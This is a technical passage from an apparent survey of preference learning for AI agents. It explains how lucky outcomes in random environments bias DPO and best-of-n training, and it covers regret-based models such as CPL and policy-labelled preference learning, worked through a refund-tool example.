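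When the utilities are multiplied by ten, the fast tool wins most comparisons. Its win rate passes one half once they are about 3.2 times their original size. The logistic function is almost flat at both ends, so losing by 40 lowers a tool's win rate hardly more than losing by 5, and the win rate depends mostly on how often each tool comes out ahead. Multiplying the utilities by ten has the same effect as using a labeller who responds ten times as sharply to differences, so a labeller who is better at recognising the better ending makes this error worse.

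DPO fits its scores to this win rate. Suppose the agent's closing message is fixed, so that only the choice of tool affects the log-ratio score. Let d be the fast tool's score minus the reliable tool's. It is the same whether or not the fast tool worked, so the average loss over many pairs with different tools is

L(d) = −P · log σ(d) − (1 − P) · log σ(−d).

Its derivative is σ(d) − P, which is zero when

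d = log( P / (1 − P) ).

If the reference policy uses each tool half the time and β is 1, d is −0.49 for the original utilities, compared with a true gap of −1.3. For the larger utilities, d is +0.39, compared with a true gap of −13. Unlimited data only brings d closer to these wrong values.

| Utilities | Gap in expected return | Fast tool's win rate | DPO's score gap | Use of fast tool after DPO | Use under the optimal policy |
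|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.3 | 38.1% | −0.49 | 38% | 21% |
| Ten times larger | −13 | 59.6% | +0.39 | 60% | 0.0002% |

The trained policy's odds of using the fast tool are the reference odds times (P/(1 − P))^(1/β), so a smaller β shifts the policy further towards whichever choice the labels favour. With β = 0.1 and the larger utilities, the agent would use the fast tool 98 per cent of the time.

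Luck can reverse the ranking of two actions only when it is lopsided, as with the fast tool's frequent small gains and less frequent large losses. Many shortcuts in agent work follow this pattern. Skipping a backup or a confirmation step, for example, usually saves a little time and occasionally causes serious damage. If both actions have the same distribution of luck, or if the difference in luck is symmetric around zero, the better action still wins more than half of the comparisons and only the size of the gap is wrong.

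When outcomes are either success or failure, the learned scores rank actions correctly, but the gaps between scores still do not match the differences in success rate. Two actions that succeed 70 and 60 per cent of the time get a score gap of log(0.28/0.18), or 0.44, from pairs in which one succeeds and the other fails. Actions that succeed 99 and 98 per cent of the time get a larger gap of 0.70, although their success rates differ by only one percentage point.

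The distortion comes from averaging before undoing the link function. Zhang and Ying (2024) reverse the order in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*. They show each pair of runs to many evaluators, estimate the probability of preference for that pair, and apply the inverse of σ to recover the difference in realised returns before averaging over pairs. In the refund task, this difference is 0.5 when the fast tool works and −4 when it fails, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.3, which is the correct value.

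Zhang and Ying's method needs many labels. With one evaluator per pair, the estimated probability is 0 or 1 and inverting it gives an infinite value, so they cap the estimates and use large panels of evaluators. In their main experiment, they collected 1,000 pairs between policy updates and had 1,000 simulated evaluators judge each pair. The agent moved for 20 steps on a five-by-five grid of rewards and penalties, and each move went in the opposite direction with probability 0.4.

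Their method reached an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a reward model followed by reinforcement learning and −4.13 for DPO. They suggest that DPO did poorly because its loss isn't valid with random transitions and because it stayed close to a poor reference policy. The reference policy probably explains most of the poor result, because a version of DPO that kept collecting new runs used the same kind of loss and reached 1.71. The remaining gap of about 0.2 is a better estimate of how much the loss itself lowers the return on this task, though the methods also differ in other ways.

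*Sign-SZPO* (2025) instead assumes that evaluators compare the average returns of two batches of runs, so much of the luck cancels out before they choose. For the refund task with the larger utilities, batches of ten runs would reduce the fast tool's win rate from 59.6 to 3.3 per cent. The method works even if the link function is unknown, but evaluators must judge a whole batch at once.

Some preference labels don't contain enough information for any method to identify the better action. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, consider a choice between a certain middling outcome and a gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes. A noiseless labeller always prefers best to middling and middling to worst. Those labels fit utilities of 0.5 for the best outcome, 0 for the middling one and −1 for the worst, which make the gamble worth −0.25. They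 also fit utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5, which make it worth +0.25. Even someone who knew every transition probability and had unlimited labels of this kind couldn't tell from them which action is better.

Inconsistent labels can be more useful than consistent ones because how often a labeller changes their mind reveals the size of the difference between two runs. If the link function is known and never flat, Wang and colleagues can estimate these differences by repeatedly comparing runs with one fixed run, then use ordinary reinforcement learning, even with random transitions. The logistic function meets this condition if returns are bounded, but its slope can shrink exponentially with the length of the task, so the method may need very many comparisons.

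### Preferences that go in a circle

Win rates can also fail to rank policies at all. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) first describes one policy that earns 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and another that always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average but loses 90 per cent of noiseless comparisons. The paper then gives an example with three policies, here called A, B and C, each of which makes a single choice and receives a random return.

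| Policy | Possible returns | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (20%) or 0.01 (80%) | 0.208 |
| B | 0.02 (always) | 0.02 |
| C | 0.5 (60%) or 0 (40%) | 0.30 |

B beats A whenever A gets 0.01, which is 80 per cent of the time. C beats B whenever C gets 0.5, which is 60 per cent of the time. A beats C when C gets nothing (40 per cent) and when A gets 1 and C gets 0.5 (0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent), for a total of 52 per cent. The preferences therefore form a cycle.

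DPO gives each action one score, and no set of scores can reproduce circular preferences. If the data contain each pairing equally often, the best fit ranks the actions by total wins, with B first. With β at 1 and a reference policy that chooses each action equally often, the trained agent would choose B 42 per cent of the time, C 36 per cent and A 22 per cent, even though B has the lowest expected return. A different mix of pairings would give a different ranking, even with the same task and labeller.

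The circle depends on a labeller that almost always prefers the higher return, even when the gap is small. The returns here are small enough that a Bradley-Terry labeller stays on the nearly straight middle part of the logistic curve, so win rates closely follow expected returns. If the returns were 1,000 times larger, even the smallest gap would almost always decide the comparison, and the circle would reappear.

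Xu and colleagues give two conditions under which this can't happen. One is a linear link, where the probability of preferring a run is one half plus a constant times the difference in return. Because the link is linear, averaging it over outcomes gives the same result as applying it to the average outcome. The policy's win rate is therefore exactly one half plus the constant times the difference in *expected* return. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already used this kind of link.

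A linear link has to be shallow when returns vary widely, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Refund outcomes range from −3 to 1.5, so the constant can be at most 1/9. At that maximum, the fast tool would win 0.5 − 1.3/9, or 36 per cent, of comparisons. Multiplying the utilities by ten would lower the maximum constant to 1/90 and leave the win rate unchanged. But the labels for small differences would be close to coin flips. This may be why Xu and colleagues' algorithm lost its advantage over earlier methods on a small grid task when they tested it with a very shallow linear link.

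The other condition is that transitions are deterministic and the labeller prefers the higher return with the same probability however large the difference. Each policy then produces one trajectory with one return, and because returns can be ranked, preferences between policies can't be circular. The proof assumes that policies are deterministic too. A language-model agent samples its actions, so such policies could still produce circular win rates in a deterministic environment. This would be less of a problem for DPO, because it scores sequences of actions, and each sequence has one fixed return when the environment is deterministic.

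If the preferences form a cycle, one can still look for a von Neumann winner, which is a policy (possibly randomised) that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Wang and colleagues show how to find one with methods from game theory. In the example above, the von Neumann winner chooses A 24 per cent of the time, B 5 per cent and C 71 per cent. Its expected return is 0.265, which is lower than the return from always choosing C. In the refund task with the larger utilities, the von Neumann winner always uses the fast tool. This approach solves the problem of contradictory rankings but still ignores the size of each win.

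### Preferred runs are luckier than average

Luck averages zero over all runs of an action, but its average over the preferred runs is positive. Suppose an agent uses each of two refund tools half the time, and a Bradley-Terry labeller compares two of its runs. The fast tool works in 60 per cent of all the runs that use it but in 90 per cent of the preferred ones, where its luck term averages about +1.3. Someone who read only the preferred runs would think the tool fairly dependable.

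A simple way to learn from good runs is to fine-tune the model to imitate them and drop the rest. This discards most of the evidence about how the fast tool fails, and sampling more runs makes the problem worse. The table shows what happens when a noiseless program chooses the best of several runs.

| Runs sampled per task | Best run used the fast tool | Best-versus-worst pairs with different tools that favour the fast tool |
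|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 60% |
| 4 | 76% | 66% |
| 8 | 94% | 75% |

With eight runs, there is a good chance that at least one call to the fast tool worked, and such a run always ranks first. The last column covers preference training on the best and worst of the sampled runs, which Xiong and colleagues list among popular ways to build pairs. With eight runs, 78 per cent of these pairs compare a lucky call to the fast tool with an unlucky one, so they contain no information about which tool to choose. Most of the pairs that do compare the two tools favour the wrong one.

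Choosing the best of many runs can also favour an action that would lose almost every direct comparison. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, while a safe action always gives 1. The risky action averages 0.5 and loses 95 per cent of comparisons with the safe one. If the agent tries each action half the time and the trainer keeps the best of every 32 runs, the risky action appears in 56 per cent of the runs that the agent learns to imitate.

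Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this error because it also uses the runs that ended badly. Over many runs, the fast tool's credit averages to its expected utility of −0.3. Sakib makes the related point that when graders wrongly fail some correct runs, the average update gets smaller but keeps its direction, provided the algorithm only subtracts the mean reward of a group of runs. Many algorithms also divide by the spread of rewards, which can change the expected update.

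An agent's own mistakes can gain credit in much the same way. *CLEANER* (2026) considers an agent that writes faulty code, repairs it and then solves the problem. Rewarding the whole run also reinforces the faulty call, which can entrench poor tool use. These errors come from the agent rather than from chance events in the environment, so the paper isn't direct evidence about luck, but in both cases a good outcome reinforces a bad action.

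Extra checks on the preferred run help only if they assess the decision. *TriPhysBench* requires a preferred solution to have the right answer and a minimum quality score, partly to avoid reinforcing flawed reasoning. A similar check on refunds would need to assess whether the fast tool was a sensible choice, because every lucky run would pass if the check only confirmed that the record was tidy and the money arrived.

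### When caution is a real preference

An agent that avoids variable outcomes may be doing what people want, so calling its caution a bias requires saying which preferences about risk are legitimate. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study preferences between whole distributions of trajectories without assuming an underlying reward function. They call a policy optimal if no other policy is better from any point that a run could reach.

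Even if preferences rank every pair of distributions without going in a circle, there may be no policy that is optimal both before a run and partway through it. In one example, observations are random, and the goal is to use a particular action as often as possible if the run is certain to begin in a given way, and as rarely as possible otherwise. Before the run, no policy can guarantee that beginning, so the best plan never uses the action. If the run then happens to begin that way, the best plan from there is to use it.

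The missing condition is consistency. If B is at least as good as A, then B must still be at least as good after each is mixed with the same third distribution in the same proportion. Random events create such mixtures because an action may lead to one of several futures. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if preferences over attainable trajectories are complete, transitive and consistent, there is an optimal policy that never randomises. The win rates in the example with A, B and C aren't transitive, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

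Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences amount to maximising an expected reward if and only if they meet two stronger conditions. First, mixing two distributions with a third in the same proportion must never create or remove a tie between them. Second, if distribution B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B.

A double refund may be much worse for a shop than the money lost, because it also angers a customer and takes staff an hour to correct. The shop should therefore give that outcome a lower utility, and maximising expected utility will then produce the appropriate caution. Disliking variation in money is compatible with the theorem, but disliking variation in utility as well counts the same concern twice if the utilities already reflect everything the shop cares about.

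Some reasonable goals fit no reward function. In one of Colaço Carr and colleagues' examples, any option with no chance of an event of "unacceptable risk" is better than any option with some chance of it, however small. For a shop, that event might be deleting a customer's records. These preferences violate both of the stronger conditions but satisfy consistency, so an optimal policy still exists. A labeller who held them wouldn't be making a mistake by rejecting a tool with a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the records, and training that averaged everything into one expected return would misrepresent those preferences.

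The distortions from chance outcomes change with the scale of the utilities and the number of runs an engineer decides to sample. The shop's or its customers' attitude to risk wouldn't depend on either. Multiplying all of a person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities by ten doesn't change which gambles they should accept, but in the refund task it makes DPO switch from the reliable tool to the fast one. The long shot loses 95 per cent of direct comparisons but supplies most of the imitated runs when the trainer samples 32 at a time.

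The bias can also make an agent appear risk-averse. Nine times out of ten, a policy that always earns 0.01 ends slightly ahead of one with a 10 per cent chance of earning 1, so the agent is trained mostly on comparisons that favour the certain reward. The labeller may not be risk-averse and may never have considered the odds, having seen only how the runs ended. A direct test is to describe both options with their probabilities before either is run, and ask which one the agent should take. If the labeller still chooses the certain 0.01, the caution reflects their own preference and training should respect it.

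## Scoring decisions by regret and optimal advantage

A labeller who judges decisions should give the choice of the fast refund tool the same score whether or not the tool worked. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) define a score with this property, called regret, which measures how much expected return a run's decisions gave up compared with optimal ones. They propose that models of human preference use regret instead of realised return.

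### Removing luck from the score

Their labellers compare segments, which are short stretches of a trajectory that may stop before the task is finished. Realised reward is a poor guide to the quality of a segment. Suppose an agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both earn −2, although most people would prefer the first segment. The first segment has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them.

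Knox and colleagues begin with deterministic transitions. If V is the value under an optimal policy, the regret of a segment is

regret_d = V(s₀) − [ Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) + V(s_end) ].

The bracket adds the reward the agent collected in the segment to the reward an optimal policy could still collect from the segment's last state. The formula therefore measures how much of the starting value the agent lost during the segment.

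Random transitions break this formula, because an optimal action can lead to a bad state and a poor action can lead to a good one. The correction is to add, at each step, the difference between what happened and what the agent could expect:

[ r(sₜ,aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) ] − Q(sₜ,aₜ)

This is the luck term for one step. When we add it to that step's deterministic regret, the realised reward and the value of the realised next state both cancel:

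V(sₜ) − [ r(sₜ,aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) ] + [ r(sₜ,aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) ] − Q(sₜ,aₜ) = V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ,aₜ)

The right-hand side does not depend on which state came next. A segment's regret is therefore the negative sum of its optimal advantages, with no luck term. Luck can still affect which choices the agent faces later. For example, after a failed refund the agent has to choose how to recover, and regret scores that choice too. But an agent that always chooses optimally has zero regret on every path.

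Luck averages to zero, so the average sum of advantages over a policy's runs equals its expected return minus the optimal value. Average regret therefore ranks policies in the same order as expected return.

In the refund task without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always uses the reliable tool, so V is 1.

| Run | Realised return | Deterministic regret | Luck term | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
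| Reliable tool | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast tool, works | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1.8 | 1.3 |
| Fast tool, fails | −3 | 4 | −2.7 | 1.3 |

The deterministic formula gives the lucky run a negative regret, as if the agent had done better than optimal. The general formula gives both fast runs a regret of 1.3. The regret preference model applies the logistic function to the difference in regret, so the labeller prefers the reliable run 79 per cent of the time, regardless of how the fast tool turned out. Adding a KL penalty changes V but not the gap of 1.3.

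The regret and return models give identical preference probabilities if transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and end in a terminal one. This is because the starting value cancels, the final value is zero and there is no luck. Two written answers to one prompt meet these conditions, so for ordinary DPO it makes no difference which model describes the labeller. Two complete agent runs of the same task also share a start and both end, but their transitions may be random. If they are, the score gap between the runs differs between the two models by exactly the difference in the runs' luck.

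Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat the deterministic formula as a separate preference model called change in expected return. In a random environment, a run's score under this model depends on the state it happened to reach, and for complete runs of the same task the model gives the same preferences as realised return. They also point out that Knox and colleagues' comparison with human labels used deterministic transitions. So that comparison can't show whether people discount luck.

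### Learning the value of a gamble

Knox and colleagues use a small example to show what return labels leave out. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. A noiseless labeller who compares returns prefers winning to the safe action and the safe action to losing. If the prize were 9, the labels would be the same, but the safe action would be better because the risky one would average −0.5. Like the labels for Wang and colleagues' gamble, these are ordinal, so they rank outcomes without showing how far apart they are.

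With a prize of 11, a labeller who compares regret would prefer either risky run to the safe one, even the run that lost 10. With a prize of 9, they would prefer the safe run to both risky runs. In each case they would be indifferent between the winning and losing runs, since both came from the same decision.

Knox and colleagues prove that, in general, unlimited regret labels for every pair of segments of a given length determine the set of optimal policies. Segments with zero regret rank highest and contain only optimal actions, so they show which actions are optimal in each state. The proof holds for noiseless labels and for noisy ones that favour the segment with lower regret more than half the time. The extra information comes from the labeller, who must weigh the payoffs by their probabilities before answering.

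The researchers also tested both models on randomly generated five-by-five grids. Each ordinary move gave a reward of −1, and one safe final cell gave a reward of 50. The grids also had one, two or seven risky final cells, each of which gave a high or a low reward with equal probability. For each grid, a program labelled 3,000 pairs of three-action segments, whose starts and actions were random. The learner fitted a reward function to the labels, and the researchers checked whether the resulting policy was close to optimal under the true rewards. The table shows how often it was, out of ten grids.

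| High / low payoff | Average payoff | Regret, noiseless or noisy labels | Return, noiseless labels | Return, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 / −50 | 475 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 / −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 / −1,000 | −450 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Payoffs of 1 and −50 are an easy test because even the higher one is worse than the safe 50. Payoffs of 100 and −1 average almost the same as the safe cell, so a wrong choice may reduce the expected return only slightly. The remaining two settings are more informative. With payoffs of 1,000 and −50, the gamble is far better than the safe cell, but the return model failed on every grid. Even a logistic labeller is nearly noiseless when returns differ by hundreds, so it is hard to infer the size of the differences from its labels. Noisy labels did help with payoffs of 100 and −1,000, but the payoffs don't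 clearly explain why they helped only there.

In each arm of the experiment, the learner assumed the same preference model that had generated its labels. The program that produced the regret labels had access to the true rewards and probabilities, so those labels already included the averages that the return learner had to infer. The experiment therefore shows how useful regret labels would be if someone could supply them, but it doesn't show that people do, or that a regret-based learner can correct labels that reflect outcomes. In a separate test on deterministic grids, Knox and colleagues swapped the labels and learners. Each learner did best with labels from its own preference model, and the return learner performed better with regret labels than the regret learner did with return labels.

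### Contrastive Preference Learning

Fitting a reward function to regret labels is expensive because each change to the rewards changes the optimal policy, and with it V and Q. Knox and colleagues approximated these values from a stock of policies computed in advance, which is practical on small grids. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove the reward function altogether. Their method, CPL, starts from the regret model:

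P(τ⁺ preferred to τ⁻) = σ( Σ A(sₜ⁺,aₜ⁺) − Σ A(sₜ⁻,aₜ⁻) )

Here A is the optimal advantage, τ⁺ is the preferred segment and τ⁻ is the other. (Hejna and colleagues also discount later steps, which doesn't affect the argument.)

One could train a network to predict A and then derive a policy from it, but most functions of states and actions aren't the optimal advantage for any reward. Hejna and colleagues use an objective that pays the agent a bonus for entropy, or randomness in its choices, with a weight of α. Under this objective, the optimal advantages have to satisfy

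Σₐ exp( A(s,a) / α ) = 1

in every state. Enforcing this condition directly on a large network is intractable.

But a set of positive numbers that add up to one is a probability distribution, and in this case the distribution is the optimal policy itself. So A(s,a) = α log π_opt(a|s), and the preference model becomes

P(τ⁺ preferred to τ⁻) = σ( α Σ log π_opt(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) − α Σ log π_opt(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻) ).

As in DPO, the policy being trained then replaces π_opt. The policy's probabilities sum to one throughout training, so its implied advantages always satisfy the condition. At every stage, the policy is optimal for some reward function, although perhaps not yet the right one.

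Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the true optimal policy from unlimited labels that follow the regret model. At the minimum of the loss, the predicted probabilities match the labeller's for every pair, so the learned and true sums of advantages can differ only by the same constant for every segment. Summing the exponentials over every possible last action removes that action from the comparison, because both sets of exponentials add up to one. Repeating this for each earlier action shows that the constant is zero and that the learned and true advantages agree for each individual action.

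The same argument works with a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus. The advantage is then the log-ratio from the token-level derivation, and the loss has the same form as Xiong and colleagues' M-DPO loss. Hejna and colleagues call it "essentially a multi-step generalization of DPO".

### The same loss with different labels

Xiong and colleagues start from labels that follow returns, so they have to convert returns into log-ratios, and the luck term remains after the conversion. Hejna and colleagues use labels that follow advantages, which equal log-ratios even in a random environment. Because their Bellman equation averages over next states instead of using the state that occurred, their derivation works without deterministic transitions as long as the labels follow the optimal advantage.

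Whether the loss is biased depends on what the labels measure, and the trajectories and training code could be identical in both cases. With return labels, DPO trained the agent to use the fast tool 38 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent when the utilities were ten times larger. With advantage labels and the original utilities, the fast tool wins 21 per cent of comparisons. The fitted gap is log(0.21/0.79), or −1.3, and the trained agent uses the fast tool 21 per cent of the time, which is optimal under the penalty. With the larger utilities, the fast tool wins about two comparisons in a million and the gap is −13, which is also correct. A realistic dataset would be too small to measure a gap that large, but it would reliably show which tool is better.

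The labels must also use the advantage that matches the training objective. In one version of the refund task, the agent can pass a failed refund to staff for a total utility of −1. A labeller who assumes that the agent will always do so values the fast tool at 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.5, which is 0.5 less than the reliable tool. Under the KL penalty with β at 1, the correct gap is 0.73, because the optimal policy still does nothing after 12 per cent of failures and incurs a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Hejna and colleagues suggest that people might give labels that reflect this penalty if they see only a fixed set of behaviours and don't imagine much beyond them.

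Even correct labels may not determine the policy if the data are limited. Suppose there are three actions, the dataset compares only the first two, and each is preferred half the time. A policy that never uses the third action can then have the same loss as one that uses it 80 per cent of the time. Hejna and colleagues reduce this problem by giving less weight to the log-probabilities of the rejected segment, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions.

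The main tests of CPL used six simulated robot-arm tasks. The runs came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and the regret labels came from the Q-function of another policy trained to succeed every time. With the sparser set of comparisons and direct access to the robot's state, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When learning from images, CPL trained 1.6 times faster than a method that first learned a reward function, and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

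CPL's results with human labels were mixed. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, CPL scored 109.1 and the method that learned a reward function scored 88.6. On one from a walking robot, CPL scored 48.3 and the other method scored 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking-robot labels didn't follow regret, because one person had produced them using rules planned in advance. The robot-arm results show that the loss works when the labels come from a policy that has already solved the task. None of these tests varied how random the environment was.

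*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies regret to language models. It derives the log-ratio relation with an average over next states and reports gains in mathematical reasoning and on human preference data. In its experiments, the state is the question followed by the model's reasoning steps so far, so the model's own output determines the next state. The gains support using regret to judge partial reasoning, but the experiments don't test whether regret removes luck.

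### When advantage is mistaken for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when an engineer fits the usual return model to labels that follow regret. The reward model assigns a number to each step so that the sums predict the labels. Because the labels follow regret, these numbers approximate advantages. The engineer doesn't realise this and runs reinforcement learning as if they were rewards.

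With exact advantages, this mistake does little harm. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage, so the highest possible total from any state is zero. An agent reaches that total by choosing an optimal action at each step, so the original optimal policies are still optimal. The main drawback is wasted computation, because the agent could have just chosen the action with the highest advantage.

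The estimated scores can all be off by a constant, because adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change the predicted preference between two segments of the same length. The best action's score may therefore not be zero. If the scores around a loop have a positive total, the agent can collect reward forever by repeating the loop and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish even when it should continue. A tool-using agent might repeat harmless calls in the first case and stop early in the second.

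Knox and colleagues compared using the learned scores as rewards with choosing the highest-scoring action directly. They ran 1,080 trials on 90 small grids, and the two approaches performed differently in 75 of them. In 73 of those, the bias towards or away from finishing predicted which approach did better. Adding steps after the end of the task, with reward fixed at zero, brought the best action's score closer to zero but didn't remove the problem.

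This offers another explanation for a common practice in training chat models. Developers have fitted a reward model to comparisons of single replies and then trained the chat model as if the conversation ended after each reply. This ignores everything that happens later if the scores are rewards, but if labellers judged how well each reply served the rest of the conversation, the scores are advantages and choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. Labellers who compare replies before the user has answered also can't be influenced by what the user happens to say next.

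Treating return labels as advantages can be more damaging. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes an agent that can stay in a good state for a tiny negative reward per step or move to a bad state for a reward of 0. Every action in the bad state gives a reward of −1. A labeller who compares only immediate rewards prefers the move, so a learner that treats this label as an advantage will leave the good state. Training with a log-ratio loss on outcome labels leads to a similar error whenever the fast refund tool happens to work.

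### The labeller's knowledge

To judge advantage, a labeller has to know how the environment behaves and what an optimal policy would do next. Marklund and Van Roy regard this as the main weakness of the regret model, since one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions that people can't make well themselves. In their example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid. A labeller who wrongly believes the grid wraps around may prefer a step away from the treasure, expecting the robot to reappear on the other side. An agent that has a correct model of the grid, and assumes the labeller does too, will infer that the labeller values the cells in that direction.

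The same thing could happen with refunds. The fast tool is worth 1.5 − 4.5p if it fails with probability p, so a labeller who believes p is below 11 per cent will prefer it to the reliable tool. The true rate is 40 per cent, and collecting more labels from the same person won't correct the mistake. *SP3O* (2026) raises the same objection and proposes a preference model that falls between return and regret, which it argues could require less knowledge of the environment.

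Marklund and Van Roy instead propose the bootstrapped return, which adds the rewards in a segment to the labeller's own estimate of the value of its final state. The method can tolerate a wrong estimate because it learns the estimate separately from the reward function. They simulated two labellers who both wanted a robot to reach a corner of a five-by-five grid, but one wrongly believed that the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same goal from both, although it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

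This solves the problem of mistaken beliefs but leaves luck in the score. When a run is complete, the final state has no further value, so the bootstrapped return equals the realised return. That can be acceptable if the developer uses the labels to learn a reward function and then finds a policy using the environment's real probabilities, because the second stage averages over possible outcomes. DPO and CPL have no second stage, so their labels must already reflect those averages.

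Regret labels don't require perfect knowledge, however. When two runs begin in the same state, that state's value cancels, so a labeller comparing first actions needs only their action values. In the refund task, anyone who believes the fast tool fails more than 11 per cent of the time will rank the tools correctly, though they may misjudge the size of the gap. When Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model, they compared its demands to a common assumption in imitation learning, that people can demonstrate near-optimal behaviour.

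Developers can also give labellers the information they lack. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people's labels followed the regret model more closely when the screen displayed each segment's regret, and also after training in the same task. Displaying regret requires a known reward function, and the effect of training didn't carry over to a new task with different rewards. The training task was also deterministic, and participants learned to calculate regret as the change in expected return, so they didn't practise discounting luck. For the refund agent, it would be more direct to show labellers the tool's measured failure rate, or to have a program calculate the expected utilities.

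Even with an accurate failure rate, we don't know how well the agent will handle failures. Optimal advantage assumes that an optimal policy takes over after each action, regardless of which policy produced the run. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that regret should instead account for the behaviour policy, because an agent that recovers badly from failures can lose more by using the fast tool.

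## Taking account of the policy that produced the trajectory

Training data for agents often come from several policies, such as successive versions of one model or different models attempting the same tasks. One run may then end better than another because the agent was better or just luckier. The discussion so far has concerned learners that credit luck to the policy. Cho and colleagues describe the reverse error, which they call likelihood mismatch, in which a learner attributes a difference between policies to chance. Their method, PPL, is meant to prevent this by attaching to each trajectory a record of the policy that produced it.

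### When a difference in skill looks like noise

Their illustration has two states, s₁ and s₂, and data from two policies. Under a suboptimal policy, s₂ scores +10 and looks better than s₁, but under the optimal policy, s₁ scores +20 and looks better than s₂. If the data record which policy acted, these preferences don't conflict, because s₁ is the better state for an agent that goes on to act well. Without that record, a learner that assumes the optimal policy produced all the data finds s₂ preferred in one case and s₁ in the other. It can explain the difference only as randomness in the environment, and may wrongly conclude that s₂ is better.

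The refund task can have the same structure. Suppose staff can now repair a failed refund at modest cost, so that handing over the case gives a total utility of 0.5, while ignoring the failure still gives −3. The reliable tool is worth 1, as before. The fast tool is worth 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1 to a careful agent that hands over every failure, but −0.3 to a careless agent that ignores them. Which tool is better therefore depends on how the agent will handle a failure.

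A Bradley-Terry labeller who takes the policy into account prefers the fast tool 52 per cent of the time when the careful agent uses it and 21 per cent of the time when the careless agent does. If each agent supplies half the data and nobody records which agent produced each comparison, the fast tool is preferred in 37 per cent of comparisons. Its fitted score is then 0.53 below the reliable tool's, although for the careful agent, which recovers well, it should be 0.1 above.

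### Two definitions of regret

The optimal-advantage form of regret is V_opt(s) − Q_opt(s,a). Cho and colleagues replace the second term with the action value of the behaviour policy μ, the policy that generated the run:

behaviour-policy regret = V_opt(s) − Q_μ(s,a)

This version also counts μ's expected later mistakes against the action. In the new refund task, the optimal policy uses the fast tool and hands over any failure, so V_opt is 1.1 at the start.

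| First action | Agent | Optimal-advantage regret | Behaviour-policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable tool | either | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fast tool | careful | 0 | 0 |
| Fast tool | careless | 0 | 1.4 |

None of these numbers depends on whether the fast tool worked in a particular run, because both action values average over the tool's outcomes. The two definitions differ only on whether the careless agent was wrong to choose a tool that a careful agent should choose.

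Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) scores runs by optimal advantage, which assumes good decisions after each action but judges the next recorded action separately. If the fast tool fails and the careless agent ignores the failure, ignoring it has its own regret of 3.5. Cho and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that CPL implicitly treats every trajectory as if the optimal policy had generated it. When labels follow this standard, CPL's guarantee of finding the optimal policy from unlimited data doesn't require the data to come from an optimal policy. Likelihood mismatch becomes a danger if labellers mark down the agent's first action because of its later habits, or if they see only a short segment and have to imagine the rest.

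PPL's regret for an action includes the expected loss from later mistakes, so adding up the regret over a run also counts those mistakes more than once. The careless agent's first action has a regret of 1.4, which already includes the 40 per cent chance of losing 3.5. If the failure then happens, ignoring it adds the full 3.5. The total averages 2.8, twice what the agent actually loses. An agent that always used a third tool worth −1 would have a lower total, 2.1, even though it earns 0.7 less on average. Optimal-advantage regret ranks the two agents correctly, averaging 1.4 for the careless agent and 2.1 for the other.

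### The cost of a worse continuation

PPL has no reward function from which to calculate Q_μ, so it needs a formula that uses only policies. Like CPL, it assumes an entropy bonus with weight α, which gives Q_opt(s,a) = V_opt(s) + α log π_opt(a|s). Suppose μ chooses one action in state s and the optimal policy then takes over. The expected return, including the bonus, is

E_μ[ Q_opt(s,a) − α log μ(a|s) ] = V_opt(s) − α · KL(μ ‖ π_opt).

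Letting μ make this single choice therefore costs exactly α times the KL divergence between the two policies in that state. If μ makes all the later choices too, the costs add up:

Q_opt(s,a) − Q_μ(s,a) = α · D(μ; s,a)

D(μ; s,a) = E[ Σ γˡ · KL( μ(·|s_l) ‖ π_opt(·|s_l) ) ], summed over l = 1, 2, …

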